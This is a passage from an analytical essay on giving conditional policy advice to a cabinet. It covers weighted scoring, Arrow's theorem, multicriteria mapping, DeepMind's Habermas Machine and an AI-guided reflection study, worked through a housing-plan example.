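Officials tend to doubt that ministers have the patience for conditional advice. When Stirling tried to interest civil servants in a study that laid out several rankings of farming methods, some told him it would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. He eventually presented it to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, and found that she immediately saw the value of setting out the alternatives. Stirling concludes that the obstacle was the people around the minister. However, he helped invent the method, and a minister who appreciates such a presentation may still find it hard to use in making a decision.

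He also cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and publishes its members' differing views and reasons. The committee shows that a body can expose disagreement and still decide on schedule. But its task is easier than choosing a housing plan. The government gives it an inflation target, so the members mostly disagree about how to meet it. Interest rates also vary only from low to high, so if each member likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite, the middle member's choice can beat any other in a majority vote. When housing plans differ in three respects, there may be no plan that beats all the others.

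One drawback of showing value conflicts is that a cabinet told that three plans are all defensible may put off the decision, or the prime minister may just pick one. A single recommendation only moves some of the power to choose to whoever set the adviser's weights before the meeting. A better protection is to agree beforehand on a deadline and a way of voting. Ministers also don't need to see every option. San Francisco's officials could handle thousands of schedules because a spreadsheet let them rule most of them out.

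### Averaging the members' weights

Averaging the three ministers' weights seems a fair way to settle the conflict, since it counts every minister equally and produces one ranking. The averages are about 0.37 for savings, 0.43 for people housed and 0.20 for regional balance. With these weights, plan C ranks first with 66 points, followed by plan B with 63.7 and plan A with 54.

If a fourth minister joins and shares the housing minister's weights, plan B wins by 66.8 to 65.3. A prime minister can therefore change the winner by choosing which departments attend, without mentioning any criteria.

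Averaging also rewards exaggeration. In the original group of three, the housing minister could pretend to care only about the number of people housed. Plan B would then win by 68.3 to 65. If the finance minister responded by pretending to care only about savings, plan C would win again, by 64 to 63. The average would then reflect the ministers' tactics more than their values, and both would have hidden their concern for the regions.

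### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty goes beyond averaging. He looked for a rule that turns the members' rankings into one group ranking and meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings and always gives a consistent order.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
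- The group's order of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member always gets her way.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four.

Majority voting fails because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. The finance minister ranks the plans A, C, B, and the regions minister ranks them C, B, A. A housing minister who ignored regional balance and gave savings a weight of 0.52 and people housed a weight of 0.48 would rank them B, A, C. Two of the three ministers would then prefer A to C, two C to B, and two B to A. The chair could get any result by choosing the order of the votes. For example, if she put B against C first, C would win that vote and then lose to A.

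Weighted scoring avoids the circle by dropping the condition that only the members' rankings of two options may affect the group's order of those two. In the exaggeration example, the housing minister's order was B, C, A both before and after she exaggerated, and the others changed nothing, but the group's order of B and C reversed. Scores show how strongly people prefer one plan to another, while Arrow's rule uses only rankings.

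Adding up the ministers' totals takes strength of preference into account, which seems sensible, since a mild preference should perhaps give way to a strong one. It also assumes that a point means as much to one minister as to another. If a point on the housing minister's scale stood for more than about 1.54 times as much as a point on her colleagues' scales, plan B would deserve to win instead of plan C. No one can tell from the scores whether it does. Amartya Sen proved in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that measuring strength of preference avoids Arrow's result only if one can also compare it between people.

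A cabinet might decide to count each minister's weights equally because ministers have equal standing. That is a reasonable political principle, but a tool that averages the weights applies it whether or not the cabinet has chosen it. The cabinet should adopt the principle knowingly, as it would a voting rule.

Arrow showed that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble. With the ministers' original weights, for example, plan C beats each rival by two votes to one. Stirling therefore goes too far in using the theorem to argue that a "definitive" science-based decision is a contradiction in terms when experts frame a question differently. An adviser should check how much the members' rankings conflict before telling them that analysis cannot help.

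### Multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping, which Stirling helped to develop in the late 1990s, keeps each person's ranking separate, so it needs no comparison between people. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) describes its first trial, which compared ways of growing oilseed rape in Britain, with and without genetic modification. Sue Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about the technology, and the food company Unilever paid for the study. According to the University of Sussex's *Case studies*, the twelve participants were leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organizations.

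Each participant went through the same steps in an interview:

1. Consider six options (organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming and GM crops under three kinds of control) and add any others.
2. Choose criteria.
3. Score every option twice on each criterion, once on optimistic and once on pessimistic assumptions.
4. Weight the criteria, look at the resulting ranking, and revise the numbers until they reflect one's view.

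The double scores turn each option's total into a range. If the finance minister thought plan A's savings might score from 70 to 90, its total would run from 55 to 67. Plan C's 63 points would fall inside that range, so she would know that her preference for plan A depended on an optimistic forecast.

Between them, the participants added 18 options and used 117 criteria. Every participant, including those from government and industry, used some criteria that existing regulation didn't cover. Organic farming tended to do best overall, though the participants disagreed, and in one industry participant's ranking it did as well as any GM option. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, which were government policy at the time, to legal ones. An average would have hidden that no other participants shared this view.

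Different weights explained only part of the participants' disagreement, which was mainly over which issues to include, how to frame them and how to measure an option's performance. An adviser that gives all ministers the same table and lets them change only the weights would miss most of such a dispute.

The method has limits. How many rankings favour organic farming depends on whom the researchers invite, so nobody should count them like votes. The participants were specialists who had little discussion with one another. People who refuse on principle to trade one good for another can express this only by excluding options. The pilot took fifteen months, far too long for most cabinet business. Much of that time went on interviews. A language model might conduct them faster, but someone would have to check that it recorded people's criteria without suggesting any.

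### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine goes in the other direction and tries to find words that a whole group can endorse. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that fair discussion among equals could produce agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in four steps:

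1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system writes and selects a revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead, and rated them clearer and less biased. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The main findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

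Arrow's theorem applies to the machine too. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, uses only rankings, so a third draft can affect which of two others ranks higher. The designers chose that rule, and a different one could sometimes pick a different statement.

For a cabinet, vagueness is probably a bigger problem. All three ministers might endorse a statement that the country needs more homes, fairly spread and at a reasonable cost, and still have no plan. A group drafting a joint statement can easily agree on reasons without agreeing on an action, the reverse of what Sunstein's lawmakers did. The machine would help more if the statement had to name a plan and the rate at which its supporters were trading savings for homes. The statement might then win less support, but the ministers would learn where they disagreed.

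### Reflection before a discussion

Another experiment used AI to prepare people for a discussion without drafting anything for them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited 1,465 Americans, of whom 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing down their own reflections, or watching an unrelated video.

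The chatbot's job was to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might reason. Strict neutrality rules barred it from arguing for or against the policy, praising or criticizing the user's view, trying to make anyone less extreme, or inventing objections just to be challenging. It replied in two or three sentences and took no part in the group discussion.

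Another language model scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which rewards behaviour such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. Preparing with the chatbot raised scores in groups whose members disagreed at the start but made no difference where everyone was on the same side.

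The chatbot also changed when people reconsidered their views:

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change over the whole study (7-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most distant members during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

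By the end, the views of people who had used the chatbot had shifted no further than the others' views, and in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer them, which seems right for these three policies. They acknowledge that a carefully neutral AI could still steer people in other cases. The chatbot's rules let it introduce one competing consideration, and someone who hears about cost may end up with a different view from someone who hears about fairness.

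The quality scores deserve more caution. Google's Gemma 4 both powered the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have favoured the kind of reasoning the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues found the scores reliable when they compared them with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages. The index also counts efforts at consensus as a mark of quality. Someone who thinks a cabinet should bring its conflicts into the open might score the same discussions differently.

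No group had to make a decision, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection leads to better decisions. But it does offer an easy way to help ministers form their own view before they see a ranking. Writing alone was not a good substitute. It made people less confident that they understood the policy, which may have been good, but it left them with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

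### Recommendations with conditions

An adviser can leave the choice of values to ministers and still give them something to act on, most directly by stating the trade-off between criteria at which the best choice changes. In the housing example, suppose each point for savings represents £1 million and each point for people housed represents 100 people. Plan A then saves £50 million more than plan B but houses 6,000 fewer people. If regional balance doesn't matter, plan B is the better choice if ministers value housing one person at more than about £8,300, and plan A is better otherwise.

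Regional balance adds a second question, which is how much ministers would pay to raise it from plan B's level to plan C's. Their answers to both questions lead to a plan:

| Value of the better regional balance | Choose A if housing one person is worth | Choose C if it is worth | Choose B if it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | less than £8,300 | never | more than £8,300 |
| £10 million | less than £5,800 | £5,800 to £10,000 | more than £10,000 |
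| £20 million | less than £1,700 | £1,700 to £13,300 | more than £13,300 |

This table fits on half a page, and nobody has to announce a figure. A minister who only knows that housing a person is worth at least £15,000 can see that plan B is her best choice on every line. With ten criteria the table would be unreadable, so the adviser would have to pick the two or three tradeoffs that most affect the result and tell ministers what it had assumed about the rest.

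Ministers who cannot agree on a rate might ask for a rule that copes with disagreement. Stirling mentions rules that experts use under uncertainty, such as choosing the option with the best possible outcome, the least bad worst outcome or the smallest regret. Under the first rule, plan B wins with 76 points from the housing minister. Under the second, plan C wins because none of the three ministers' totals for it is below 63. Regret is the gap between a plan's total and the total of that minister's favourite. The largest regret is 33 points for plan A and 13 for both B and C, so B and C tie under the third rule. The rules give different results because they reflect different attitudes to disappointing a colleague, and they also compare points between ministers. They can inform the discussion, but choosing one is again a choice of values.

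A more cautious adviser would remove only plans that another plan beats on every criterion. A fourth plan that scored 50 for savings, 50 for people housed and 80 for regional balance could go, because plan C beats it on all three. No minister would have a reason to keep it, provided the scores are right, no criterion is missing and nobody needs a backup. This test keeps some plans that would be lost if the adviser removed every plan that cannot come first. If nobody had listed regional balance, for example, plan C could not come first under any weights, but it would stay on the list as a compromise because neither rival would beat it on both remaining criteria.

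But this test rules out very few options. If two options get random scores on n criteria, the chance that one beats the other on all of them is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 25 per cent for three criteria and 0.2 per cent for ten.

The adviser can remove more options, and sometimes make an outright recommendation, if the ministers can agree on a range of plausible weights. For example, they might agree that savings and people housed each deserve at least 0.2 and regional balance at least 0.3. Because totals change in straight lines as the weights change, the adviser needs to check only the corners of this range:

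| Weights for savings, people housed, regional balance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 63 | 53 | **69** |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 45 | 68 | **69** |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 48 | 56 | **78** |

Plan C ranks first at every corner of the range of weights, and therefore everywhere in between. The ministers can accept the recommendation while still disagreeing about the exact weights, an outcome Sunstein would favor.

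Some options sometimes come out ahead even when people disagree widely. In Camden, London, four panels of twelve residents used multicriteria mapping alongside experts to compare ways to address a shortage of kidneys for transplant. The University of Sussex reports that some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide uncertainty and disagreement. A later mapping compared schemes to engineer the climate with other responses to global warming. Participants' views diverged widely, but options that cut emissions, such as renewable energy, consistently did better than the engineering schemes.

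The result then depends on which weights count as plausible. If the ministers lower the minimum for regional balance from 0.3 to 0.25, the range includes weights of 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25, with which plan B wins by 70 to 67.5. An adviser that sets the range itself could therefore produce a recommendation, or prevent one, by moving a limit slightly. The ministers should set the limits themselves, before they know which plan they favour.
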